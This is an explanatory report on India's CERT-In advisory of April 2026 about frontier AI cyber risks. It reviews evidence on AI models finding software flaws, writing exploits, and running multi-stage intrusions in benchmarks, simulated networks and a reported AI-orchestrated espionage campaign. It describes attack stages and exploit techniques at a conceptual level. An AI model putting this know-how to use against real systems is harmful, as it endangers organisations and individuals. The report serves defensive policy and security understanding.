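# CERT-In's April 2026 Advisory on Frontier AI Cyber Risks

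## What CERT-In published and why in April 2026

The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), India's national agency for cyber incidents, published the security advisory "Defending Against Frontier AI Driven Cyber Risks" on 26 April 2026. The advisory, numbered CIAD-2026-0020 and rated "high" in severity, warns that the newest AI models can find software flaws, write code to exploit them, carry an intrusion through several stages and produce convincing scams in many languages. It gives separate advice to organisations, small businesses and individuals. The advisory appeared less than three weeks after the American AI company Anthropic announced a model that it considered too dangerous to release to the public.

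### CERT-In and its notices

CERT-In works under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. Section 70B of the Information Technology Act, 2000 makes it responsible for preventing cyberattacks, monitoring threats and coordinating the response to successful attacks. The Press Information Bureau's *CERT-In* (2026), published in January, reports that the agency handled more than 2.9 million incidents in 2025 and issued 1,530 alerts, 390 vulnerability notes and 65 advisories. CERT-In also runs security drills, approves the firms that audit Indian computer systems, and oversees specialised response teams for sectors such as finance and power.

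Most of CERT-In's notices are short and concern one manufacturer's products. IIT Jodhpur, an engineering institute, reposts them in its *Latest Alerts*, where a typical entry gives the product's name, the affected versions, what an attacker could do, and a link to the update. Advisories have numbers beginning with CIAD, and those from April and May 2026 include CIAD-2026-0018, on Adobe's design software, and CIAD-2026-0021, on Apple's operating systems. The April advisory on frontier AI is numbered between these two, but it has no affected version and no single update to install, because it addresses a change in what attackers can do to any product.

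CERT-In had issued general warnings before. The government told India's Parliament that alerts on AI-enabled phishing were part of the agency's continuing work, and mentioned an earlier advisory on adversarial threats arising from AI. Such documents are advice and lack the statutory force of CERT-In's April 2022 orders on incident reporting and log keeping (the 2022 Directions). Even so, Khaitan & Co's *Frontier AI Risk Defence* (2026) expects regulators to treat the April 2026 advisory as a benchmark.

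CERT-In's past use of its severity ratings is the best guide to what they mean. It had already rated a November 2024 advisory on fraud with deepfakes (AI-generated audio, images or video that imitate real people) "high", as reported in Hindustan Times' *CERT-In issues high-severity advisory about deepfakes*. In November 2026 it chose "critical" for a campaign by an attacker it calls Crafty Falcon, according to Mint's *How AI-driven cyberattacks are targeting India's financial sector*. That campaign was stealing money from Indian financial firms, and CERT-In called the threat "active and ongoing", as quoted in Business Standard's *Cert-In warns banks, fintech firms of AI-driven fund transfer fraud*. These few cases suggest that CERT-In uses "high" for a serious general danger and "critical" for an attack in progress. The pattern is loose, since CERT-In also put "critical" in the title of an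 October 2026 note on flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, which is listed on *Cyber Suraksha*, the security portal of the securities regulator SEBI.

CERT-In labelled the April advisory "high". *India Raises the Alarm* (Kumar, 2026), an article for the non-profit organisation CyberPeace, introduces it as CERT-In's "most critical", but that phrase is Kumar's own. CERT-In's later guidelines on auditing AI systems contain a four-step scale from "low" to "critical", which grades the AI systems under audit and does not apply to advisories.

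### The basic terms, on one web server

Suppose an online shop's web server runs PHP 8.4.20. In October 2026 CERT-In published a note on a PHP flaw that affected all 8.4 versions before 8.4.27. A remote attacker could use the flaw to read sensitive information or run their own commands on the server. A vulnerability is a flaw like this one, in software or in its configuration. It is a zero-day if an attacker discovers it before PHP's maintainers know of it, so that no fix exists.

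An attacker who knows about the flaw still needs an exploit to get into the shop's server. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability, such as a web request crafted to make PHP execute a command hidden inside it. Version 8.4.27 is the patch, the update that removes the vulnerability. Until the shop installs it, the exploit still works on its server, and the flaw is now publicly known.

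Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such a model can read PHP's source code and identify the faulty lines, which helps both PHP's maintainers and attackers. An AI agent is an AI system that plans a task and carries it out over many steps with software tools. Given the shop's web address, an agent could find out which version of PHP the server runs, try an exploit, read the error message, correct the exploit and try again, without a person directing each attempt.

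### From Project Glasswing to the advisory

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, according to News Arena India. The company said the model could outperform humans at security tasks and had found and exploited thousands of bugs in major operating systems and web browsers. It gave only selected partners access, through a programme named Project Glasswing, so that they could use the model to look for vulnerabilities. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), from California's state cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), dates the release to those partners to 14 April. The partners may have received access a week after the announcement, or one of the dates may be wrong.

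Restricting the release of a model that finds flaws is meant to give selected defenders time to write patches before attackers obtain something comparable. The plan depends on which defenders are chosen and on whether the restriction holds. Anthropic soon had to acknowledge that someone had gained unauthorised access to Mythos, as News Arena India also reported. *The Making of a Mythos*, published by MP-IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi, objects that the arrangement creates an asymmetry between those with access and those without, and concludes that India must update or replace the old systems in its critical infrastructure. For a country in that position, general advice on defence was one of the few responses available at short notice.

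The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore acted first, publishing its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 15 April. The advisory lists protective measures for enterprises.

In India, the immediate concern was the banks. Surabhi (2026), in *Mythos impact*, reports that Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman discussed the risk with the heads of banks, the Reserve Bank of India and the IT ministry on 23 April. According to the state broadcaster News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026), the meeting was about the possible misuse of new AI models to turn software vulnerabilities into weapons. Sitharaman called the threat unprecedented. She asked the Indian Banks' Association to set up a joint response mechanism, told banks to hire the best security specialists available and report anything suspicious to CERT-In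 immediately, and proposed that banks and CERT-In share threat intelligence in real time. CERT-In was represented at the meeting, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Triggers Bank Security Alarm, FM Sitharaman Steps In*, which also reports the authorities as saying that Indian systems remained secure.

CERT-In released its advisory three days later, late on the Sunday. Business Standard called it the government's first policy response to Claude Mythos, and the sequence of events supports that reading. By then the scope had grown from banks to every organisation and every citizen with a phone. Outlook Business reported that Sitharaman, speaking in Pune after the meeting, said India needed "something new, something far more versatile" against the coming threats. CERT-In's advisory was more conservative in tone: "Baseline cybersecurity controls remain critical and should be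 rigorously enforced." Nearly everything it recommended was already standard practice in the security profession, and it mainly changed the pace at which organisations were expected to act.

### What the advisory contains

CERT-In began with the capabilities of frontier models. The Indian Express gives the fullest account and reproduces seven of them, which amount to the following:

1. Analysing large bodies of source code for vulnerabilities, both known ones and zero-days.
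2. Developing exploits faster, including proof-of-concept code (a minimal demonstration that an attack works) for vulnerabilities only just made public.
3. Automated reconnaissance, which means mapping a target's systems and weak points before an attack. The targets include cloud services and APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data.
4. Harvesting passwords and other credentials, and working out which of them open a path to further systems.
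5. Writing phishing messages and impersonating people, convincingly and in several languages.
6. Running an attack of several stages. This includes planning for privilege escalation (obtaining an administrator's rights) and for lateral movement (spreading from the first compromised machine to others).
7. Turning vulnerabilities into working attacks quickly, and adapting those attacks as circumstances change.

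Many of the listed items are closely related. Items 1, 2 and 7 concern flaws in software, and items 2 and 7 describe much the same thing. Items 3, 4 and 6 are stages of a single intrusion. Only item 5 concerns attacks aimed at people, but it accounts for most of what CERT-In told individuals to watch for.

The advisory then lists the possible consequences, which Financial Express quotes in full: unauthorised access, disruption of services, theft of data, compromised identities, financial fraud, impersonation, "persistent compromise of operational environments" and "cascading compromise". Persistent compromise means that an intruder stays inside working systems after the first break-in. Cascading compromise means that the damage spreads from one organisation to others through the connections between their systems, such as those between a bank and its payment supplier.

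The advice to organisations is by far the longest part. CERT-In asked them to monitor their systems more closely, review logs more often, install critical patches within 24 hours of release, and treat any newly disclosed critical flaw in common software as exploitable "within hours, not weeks". It also asked them to require multi-factor authentication (MFA), a login that needs a second proof of identity besides the password, on everything that faces the internet, to take unnecessary systems off the public internet and keep an inventory of those that remain, and to replace old remote-access equipment. CERT-In recommended network segmentation, which divides a network into isolated parts to make it harder for an intruder to move between them, and Zero Trust, a design that checks every access request, wherever it comes from. It also recommended staff training and response plans that can handle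 several attacks at once, and instructed organisations to preserve logs and report suspicious activity to CERT-In.

CERT-In recommended cheaper measures for micro, small and medium enterprises (MSMEs): automatic updates, MFA, employee training, outsourced security services, and no unverified AI tools in systems that run the business. It advised individuals to update their devices, use a different strong password for each account, back up their data, and verify any urgent call or video message about money, since the voice or face may be a deepfake. Shrivastava, in *India's Cert-In warns of AI-led cyber threats, lists protection steps*, covers the advice for individuals in the most detail, including the type of Wi-Fi encryption that CERT-In prefers.

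### Which models CERT-In named

Press accounts connect three models with the advisory: Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Cyber. They disagree about who brought them in.

News reports differ on whether CERT-In itself named specific models. Business Standard quotes CERT-In as saying that general-purpose models "such as Claude Mythos" show a marked increase in cyber capability. Shrivastava, in the same newspaper, reports that CERT-In cited GPT-5.5 as an example and also referred to Mythos. Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026) also presents both models as part of the alert. The Indian Express, however, mentions Mythos only in its own background paragraph. So does the agency report in Lokmat Times, *CERT-In warns of rising AI-driven cyber threats amid ‘Mythos’ concerns* (2026), though its headline also presents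 the model as a source of general concern. GPT-5.4 Cyber appears in the opening sentence of the Financial Express article, which is the newspaper's own introduction.

None of these accounts quotes CERT-In naming a model. Business Standard and The Indian Express both paraphrase what is plainly the same sentence, about discovering vulnerabilities in widely used software, analysing source code and chaining together multi-stage attacks. Their wording is almost identical, but only Business Standard's version mentions Claude Mythos. A reporter could have added the name, but it seems more likely that The Indian Express left it out. CERT-In probably did name Mythos, and probably GPT-5.5, as examples. GPT-5.4 Cyber looks like a newspaper's addition.

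The answer makes little difference to the advice. CERT-In warned about a class of systems and expected more of them to "emerge and mature in near future", so organisations could not assume they were safe because Anthropic had restricted one model. Other Indian authorities referred to Mythos more openly. SEBI, the securities regulator, put "like Mythos" in the title of its 5 May advisory.

### A warning about capabilities

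CERT-In stated as fact that the models can do these things at a speed and scale that used to require teams of skilled experts. It was more cautious about criminals, writing that such capabilities "could lower the barrier to entry for malicious cyber actors" and could speed up attacks and enlarge campaigns. Researchers can check the claim about the models by testing one, but the claim about criminals needs evidence from real attacks, and no press account of the advisory reports that CERT-In offered any.

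*India's CERT-In Issues High-Severity Warning on AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, is consistent with this. It classifies the advisory as a "hazard", meaning a plausible future harm, because there was no actual harm to record. Software generated the entry from news coverage, so it adds little independent evidence, but the longer newspaper reports support the classification.

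Some of that coverage overstated the warning. Zee Business first describes attacks with minimal human intervention, then a few lines later describes models attacking "without any human assistance". It also changes the persistent compromise of operational environments into a persistent threat to critical infrastructure, which is more serious. Where accounts differ, newspapers' direct quotations from CERT-In are safer to rely on.

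Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published its advisory eleven days before CERT-In's and recommended many of the same controls, including MFA, protection against denial-of-service attacks, closing unused ports, network segmentation and faster patching. Neither text is binding, a point the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) makes about Singapore's. Singapore's advisory said there were no indications of misuse so far, and press accounts of CERT-In's text report no such statement. Singapore's list of AI capabilities is also milder. It includes suggesting patches and guiding repairs, while all seven capabilities on CERT-In's list would be useful to an attacker. Singapore warned that attackers can exploit a new vulnerability within hours of publication but set no patching deadline in hours, while CERT-In set one of 24 hours. Singapore wrote only for enterprises, while CERT-In added sections for small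 firms and individuals, most of whom have no security staff to carry out the advice.

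## How AI finds software flaws and builds exploits

Three of CERT-In's seven claims concern software flaws: that frontier AI models can analyse code at large scale, speed up exploit development and rapidly weaponise newly disclosed flaws. According to Outlook Business' *AI Cyber Risks Surge*, CERT-In said the models can find weaknesses independently. Researchers have tested all three claims on real software, and the results depended heavily on how much help the model received and which defences the testers left on.

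### The test-and-repeat loop

A model looks for flaws much as a human security researcher does. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model in the weeks before announcing it. Anthropic placed a program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off environment without internet access, and gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code and guesses where a flaw might be, for example in a function that may accept more data than it has room to store. It then writes an input that should cause the error, runs the program on it and reads the result. If the error doesn't occur, the model changes the guess or the input and tries again, sometimes adding diagnostic code to see what happened inside the program. It finishes by either reporting that it found no flaw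 or submitting a bug report with steps to reproduce the failure.

A large program has too many files for one such loop. Anthropic's researchers therefore had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that processes raw data from the internet gets a 5. The researchers then started a separate agent on each file, beginning with the highest-rated. A final agent read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and important enough to pass on.

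The method depends on running the program. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had earlier asked GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to find flaws in high-risk code only by reading it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that too many of the resulting reports were false for this to work at scale. Engineers had to spend a good deal of time refuting reports that took almost no effort to produce. Newer systems have to produce a test case that fails, so they discard most of their own wrong guesses.

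A tool called AddressSanitizer can confirm errors in how a program handles memory almost automatically, by reporting any access to memory that the program should not touch. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all were genuine. Logic flaws are harder to confirm. If a login page lets a visitor skip the password, nothing crashes, and someone has to decide whether this breaks the program's rules. Carlini and colleagues found many such flaws with Mythos Preview but acknowledge that they cannot check them with the same certainty.

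### Where random testing falls short

Fuzzing, the older method of automated testing, feeds a program millions of random inputs and checks for crashes. It requires no understanding of the program. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes widely used open-source software. But some flaws appear only when an input meets several unusual conditions at once, which random inputs rarely do.

FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video, contained a flaw of this kind. FFmpeg records which numbered "slice" each part of a video frame belongs to, and it reserves one number to mean "no slice". An ordinary frame has only a handful of slices, so none of them receives the reserved number. If someone constructs a frame with tens of thousands of slices, one slice does receive it, and FFmpeg then writes outside its own memory. Fuzzers and human reviewers missed this flaw for 16 years. A reader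 can see the conflict by comparing the two pieces of code, without waiting for a crash, and Mythos Preview found it without human help.

The model also found a 20-year-old flaw in one of the older components of Mozilla's browser and a 15-year-old one that depended on rare conditions in distant parts of the code. Mozilla still uses fuzzing, and it built its AI system on its existing fuzzing infrastructure.

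Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on a thousand runs searching OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for flaws. The runs produced several dozen findings, the most serious of which was a 27-year-old flaw that let a remote attacker crash the machine. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. A small company or a criminal group could afford either sum.

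### From a flaw to a working exploit

A crash proves that a program has a flaw, but using that flaw to take control of the machine usually takes several steps. The attacker learns where the program keeps things in memory, gains the ability to change chosen parts of that memory, and then makes the program run the attacker's own instructions. Modern software obstructs each step. Address randomisation loads code at an unpredictable location. A sandbox confines a risky component, such as the part of a browser that runs a website's code, so that an attacker who controls the component does not also control the computer. Attackers therefore often need to combine several flaws.

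Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a proof of concept shows only that someone can reach or reproduce a flaw, and that an attacker may still be unable to use the flaw to do harm.

Mythos Preview sometimes found flaws without building working exploits for them. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into an exploit. The model also found many flaws that a remote attacker could trigger in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Even after several thousand scans, it could not exploit any of them remotely because of the kernel's layered defences. It did better when it started as an ordinary user already logged in to the machine. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two to four flaws into an exploit that gave that user full control.

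The model's clearest complete success was on FreeBSD, another operating system, where it found a 17-year-old flaw in a file-sharing service and wrote an exploit that gave full control to anyone who could reach the service over the internet. The work took several hours, with no human help after the first request. The usual defences happened not to cover that code. Anthropic's researchers might have assumed from reading the source alone that the defences would stop an attack, and they learned otherwise only because the model tried one. Exploit writing therefore also helps defenders by showing them which flaws to fix first.

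To use an exploit against a defended organisation, an attacker must also get it to the vulnerable system and avoid the staff and software that watch for intruders. Benchmarks of exploit writing don't measure these steps.

### What a patch gives away

Comparing a program's code before and after a patch shows which lines changed and often which check was missing, so an attacker can search a few lines instead of the whole program. Closed-source software offers some protection because its maker does not publish the code, but Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview is very good at reconstructing plausible source code from a compiled program.

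Anthropic tested this use of patches on the Linux kernel by giving the model a list of 100 known memory flaws from 2024 and 2025 and asking it to pick those that looked exploitable. The model chose 40 and tried to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user full control. More than half succeeded. For the two exploits that Anthropic described in detail, the model started with only the flaw's public identifier and a reference to the code change that fixed it. One of them, which combined several flaws, took under a day and cost less than $2,000. The same work has historically taken a skilled researcher days to weeks per flaw.

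The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore wrote that frontier models "reportedly" cut the work of finding flaws and building exploits from months to hours. Anthropic's comparison is more modest, since the experts it consulted said the work would take them weeks rather than months.

The Linux test is good evidence of speed but weaker evidence about new flaws. Patches for all the flaws in the two detailed examples had been available for more than a year, so the model may have seen discussions of them in training. In a few cases it referred to exploits that others had published. Both examples also require a permission that most well-secured machines do not grant.

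### What Anthropic and Mozilla measured

Anthropic's main comparison of Mythos Preview with earlier models used flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages. Mozilla had already fixed all of them in the next version. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 and came close in 29 more attempts by gaining partial control of the processor. The target was a test program that imitated one Firefox process without the browser's sandbox. The exploits show that the model can turn a flaw into control of a program, but none would have been enough to take over a Firefox user's computer.

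Another comparison covered about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects, with one run on each. Anthropic graded the worst crash in each run from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each reached tier 3 only once. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten separate, fully patched targets.

Mozilla announced on 21 April that Mythos Preview had helped it find 271 vulnerabilities in time for the release of Firefox 150, as Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) reported. Mozilla later rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A "high" flaw is one that normal use, such as visiting a web page, can trigger. Mozilla bases the rating on the type of memory error and generally does not build an exploit to check it. It assumes that an attacker with enough time could exploit any of these flaws. This is a sensible rule for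 deciding what to fix, but nobody has shown how many of the 271 flaws an attacker could use.

People did much of the work. Mozilla's engineers built the system that assigned files to the model, removed duplicates and tracked each report, and more than 100 people contributed code to the fixes. Mozilla does not say how much it cost to run the model. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Of the 423, 41 came from outside reporters and 111 from other internal work, some of which also used Mythos Preview.

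In earlier years, several outside researchers escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with certain shared objects in the browser's privileged main process. Mozilla responded by making those objects unchangeable by default. According to Mozilla's logs, the model tried to escape the same way many times and failed.

### Tests by outside researchers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in April on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. These challenges test skills in isolation. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. By May, the challenges were becoming too easy to measure progress. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports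 that Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six challenges that AISI expected to take a human expert eight hours or more.

Two academic benchmarks of exploit writing also appeared in May. The larger, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), is built from 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, in V8 (the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome) and in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours, without human help, to build an exploit that runs unauthorized code and retrieves a secret. A second AI system checks that the exploit used the intended flaw.

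The researchers first switched off standard defences such as address randomisation. They then turned the defences back on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved.

| Model | Solved with defences off (of 898) | Solved again with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Four other models combined | 38 | 0 |

Ordinary defences stopped more than two thirds of Mythos Preview's successes and all those of the four weakest models, so they are still worth having. Mythos Preview solved additional tasks when the researchers extended the time limit from two hours to six.

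GPT-5.5's attempts cost about $35 each on average, which comes to about $31,000 for all 898 attempts, or $260 for each of the 120 successes. GPT-5.5 also retrieved the secret in another 90 cases by exploiting an unintended flaw. The benchmark did not count these, though a real attacker would. All these results come from versions without the usual safety filters. OpenAI's default filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5 when the researchers restored them.

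The smaller benchmark is closer to CERT-In's claim about newly disclosed flaws, because the model receives the patch. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 flaws in V8, with all its normal defences on. It divides exploitation into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code, and a program verifies each step. All nine models usually reached the faulty code. Several could misuse memory inside V8's sandbox, but only Mythos Preview regularly escaped it, and it completed all the steps for 18 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 did this once, when running in OpenAI's own coding tool.

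Each attempt by Mythos Preview cost about $204. With three attempts per flaw, the whole test comes to roughly $25,000, or $1,400 for each flaw the model exploited. An exploit at the highest level gives control of one browser tab, so taking over the computer would require another flaw. For comparison, Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher to submit a working exploit for a flaw of this type.

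Neither benchmark is fully independent of the AI companies. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google co-wrote the ExploitGym paper, although their academic co-authors designed the tests. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on both benchmarks itself. Cheng and colleagues say that the ExploitBench researchers received and verified the transcripts.

### Objections to the numbers

In April many people suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating, and most of the evidence was impossible to check. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published digital fingerprints of its reports so that it can later prove it had them at the time. It concedes that a fingerprint proves nothing about what a document contains. Mozilla's announcement was more convincing because Mozilla had examined and fixed the flaws in its own code.

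Anthropic also chose its own targets. It concentrated on memory errors in C and C++ programs, since these languages leave memory safety to the programmer. Such errors are easy to verify, and the company's researchers knew them best. Anthropic argues that experts have searched these programs for decades, so the remaining flaws are hard to find. The argument is fair for FFmpeg or OpenBSD, but it does not apply to the kind of custom software that a bank or ministry runs. ExploitGym draws on a much wider selection of projects, but it also leaves out Windows, iOS and Android.

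The model's counts of severe flaws have proved less accurate. In April, Anthropic had outside experts review 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Anthropic concluded that the model had probably found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. OpenNET's *При помощи AI-модели Mythos выявлены 23 тысячи уязвимостей в открытом ПО* summarises a larger check in May. By then the model had reported 23,019 vulnerabilities in more than a thousand projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms examined 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6% were real flaws, but only 62.4% were high or critical. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be high or critical, more than a third fewer than the model reported.

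Another objection is that Mythos Preview was not much better than models already in use. The research group Epoch AI traces some of this scepticism to people who had used an earlier version of the model, and some to benchmarks on which the leading models were already near the maximum score, but it considers the jump in exploit writing real. Earlier models could also write exploits. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.2 shows how AI can generate real-world cyber exploits* describes an experiment in which an older OpenAI model produced more than 40 working exploits, at about $30 for a standard attempt and $50 for the hardest.

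Mozilla's 271 flaws were about ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148. Mozilla credits the increase to both a better model and the major improvements it had made to its own system in the meantime.

### The models of autumn 2026

ExploitBench stopped being a useful measure of the best models in less than four months. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% on it. OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days that it discovered during the test. On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, whereas Mythos Preview scored 17.5%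 in May, with 157 successes. The gap may partly reflect different time limits or settings.

The security company Irregular, in cooperation with OpenAI, tested the same model on current software and devices without planting any flaws. The testers gave the model a goal, such as running code on a particular system, and let it choose its own method. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. In one case it found a zero-day in a widely used database system and used it to run code on the server. It solved none of the challenges in the top category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

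OpenAI reached a more alarming conclusion from its own tests, in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a prepared file. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user full control. These tests were "expert-led", and OpenAI does not say how much the experts contributed. Irregular used different targets, and its standard for "fully hardened" may be stricter. Together, the results suggest that the model can defeat some well-protected products, but not reliably.

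Anthropic's later models improved more gradually. In June Anthropic described Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at skills such as exploit development. Its general-purpose Opus 5 followed in July and was better than its predecessor at finding flaws, but Anthropic judged it substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Finding a flaw and exploiting it evidently remain separate skills. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that Mythos 5.2 had improved further at finding vulnerabilities.

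Attackers may not have access to these abilities. OpenAI initially offered Astra's most advanced security functions only to a small group of testers. Models that anyone can download are harder to control, and some were good at finding flaws by July. According to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, the security company Semgrep tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on one common web flaw, in which an application fails to check whether a user may see a particular record. The model slightly outperformed Claude and cost about $0.17 per flaw found. But Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison said no downloadable model came close to Mythos in writing exploits.

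### How well the evidence supports the three claims

As of 26 April, CERT-In's claim about code analysis was well supported. Outsiders could examine the patched flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, and Mozilla had confirmed 271 more in its own browser. The claim about faster exploit development relied mainly on Anthropic's own statements. The FreeBSD exploit was a strong public example, and AISI's test results were consistent with the claim, but no outside team had yet published a large test of exploit writing with Mythos Preview. The claim about newly disclosed flaws had the least support. Anthropic's Linux experiment used old flaws, and the company chose which two examples to describe.

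By December, companies and outside testers had reproduced the results on a wide range of software, using models from two developers, and the first two claims were no longer in serious doubt. The evidence for the third claim was also much stronger. ExploitBench showed that a model can start from a patch and defeat V8's normal defences, and OpenAI's test on recent flaws made it unlikely that memorised answers explained such results. These tests measure what a model can do when its owner removes the restrictions and someone else supplies the target.

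## How AI runs an intrusion from start to finish

An exploit gets an attacker into one machine, but the attacker's target is usually on another. CERT-In's claims about reconnaissance, credential harvesting, attack paths and multi-stage attacks concern the steps from the first machine to the target. The evidence for these claims comes from tests on simulated company networks and from companies' investigations of real attacks.

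### The stages of an intrusion

An intruder targeting the online shop with the outdated PHP server begins with reconnaissance, finding out which of the shop's machines face the internet, what software they run and who works there. This work is repetitive and mostly involves reading text, so it suits an AI agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which the company's model Claude catalogued hundreds of services on the targets' networks and worked on several targets at once.

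The intruder could then get in with the PHP exploit, but a stolen password or access token (a digital key that lets a program log in) is often simpler. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, began most of their intrusions with stolen credentials. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. The search used an existing scanning tool, so not every part of an AI-assisted attack depends on AI.

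Access to a web server usually comes with limited rights, so the intruder next tries to escalate privileges through another flaw or a carelessly stored password. An intruder who succeeds can read other users' credentials and interfere with security software.

An attacker moving laterally might be trying to reach the machine that holds customers' payment details. Many companies manage their Windows computers through Active Directory, a central system that controls who can log in to which machines. Whoever controls its top administrator account controls nearly every machine. An attack path is the chain of accounts and machines that leads from the web server to that account. To find one, an agent lists the accounts, machines and permissions it can see, tries the credentials it holds, and repeats this from each new machine it reaches. In the 2025 campaign, Claude worked out by itself which stolen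 credentials opened which systems.

In the last stage, the intruder steals data or causes disruption, for instance by encrypting the shop's files and demanding a ransom. AI has changed theft in particular because it can read the stolen data. In one case from the 2025 campaign, Claude spent two to six hours copying a database, picking out the accounts with the most privileges and sorting the contents by value. A person then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the findings and approving what to take.

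### Why reliability matters

A long attack can fail at any step. If an intrusion takes ten steps and an agent succeeds at each one 90% of the time, its chance of completing all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. At 99% per step, the chance is about 90%. Over 32 steps, the length of AISI's best-known test, the chances are about 3% at the lower rate and 72% at the higher one. A moderate improvement at each step can therefore turn a model that almost never completes a long attack into one that usually does.

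This calculation is too simple, because agents can try again. With two independent chances at each 90% step, an agent gets past the step 99% of the time, and the ten-step attack succeeds about 90% of the time. The attacker can also restart the whole attack, and three full attempts at 35% each give a 72% chance that at least one succeeds. If nobody is watching the network, retries take only time and computing power. On a monitored network, each failure may raise an alarm and lead the defenders to close the path the agent was using.

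The steps also depend on one another. An administrator's password may make the next five steps trivial, and a mistake about the network's layout can make all the later steps fail. An agent that lacks the knowledge for one step may fail there however often it tries.

### The Last Ones

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to measure how well AI agents carry out whole attacks. The network has about 20 machines in four separate sections, and the attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the entire network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run of that size costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the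 Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which doesn't get nearly as far.

By the time CERT-In published its advisory, AISI had reported the first complete success, by Claude Mythos Preview. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) compares Kimi K3 with the leading American models.

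| Model | Average steps completed (of 32) | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading US models, July | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

A newer version of Mythos Preview had already completed 6 of 10 attempts in May, when GPT-5.5 completed 3, as AISI reported.

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the later of the 32 steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. The results fit this, since both models tended to fail late. If every step were equally likely to stop the agent, Mythos Preview, which finished three of its ten attempts, would have completed about 18 steps on average, but it completed 22. The same calculation gives 12 for Kimi K3, which completed 17. Ten attempts per model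 are too few to measure this tendency precisely.

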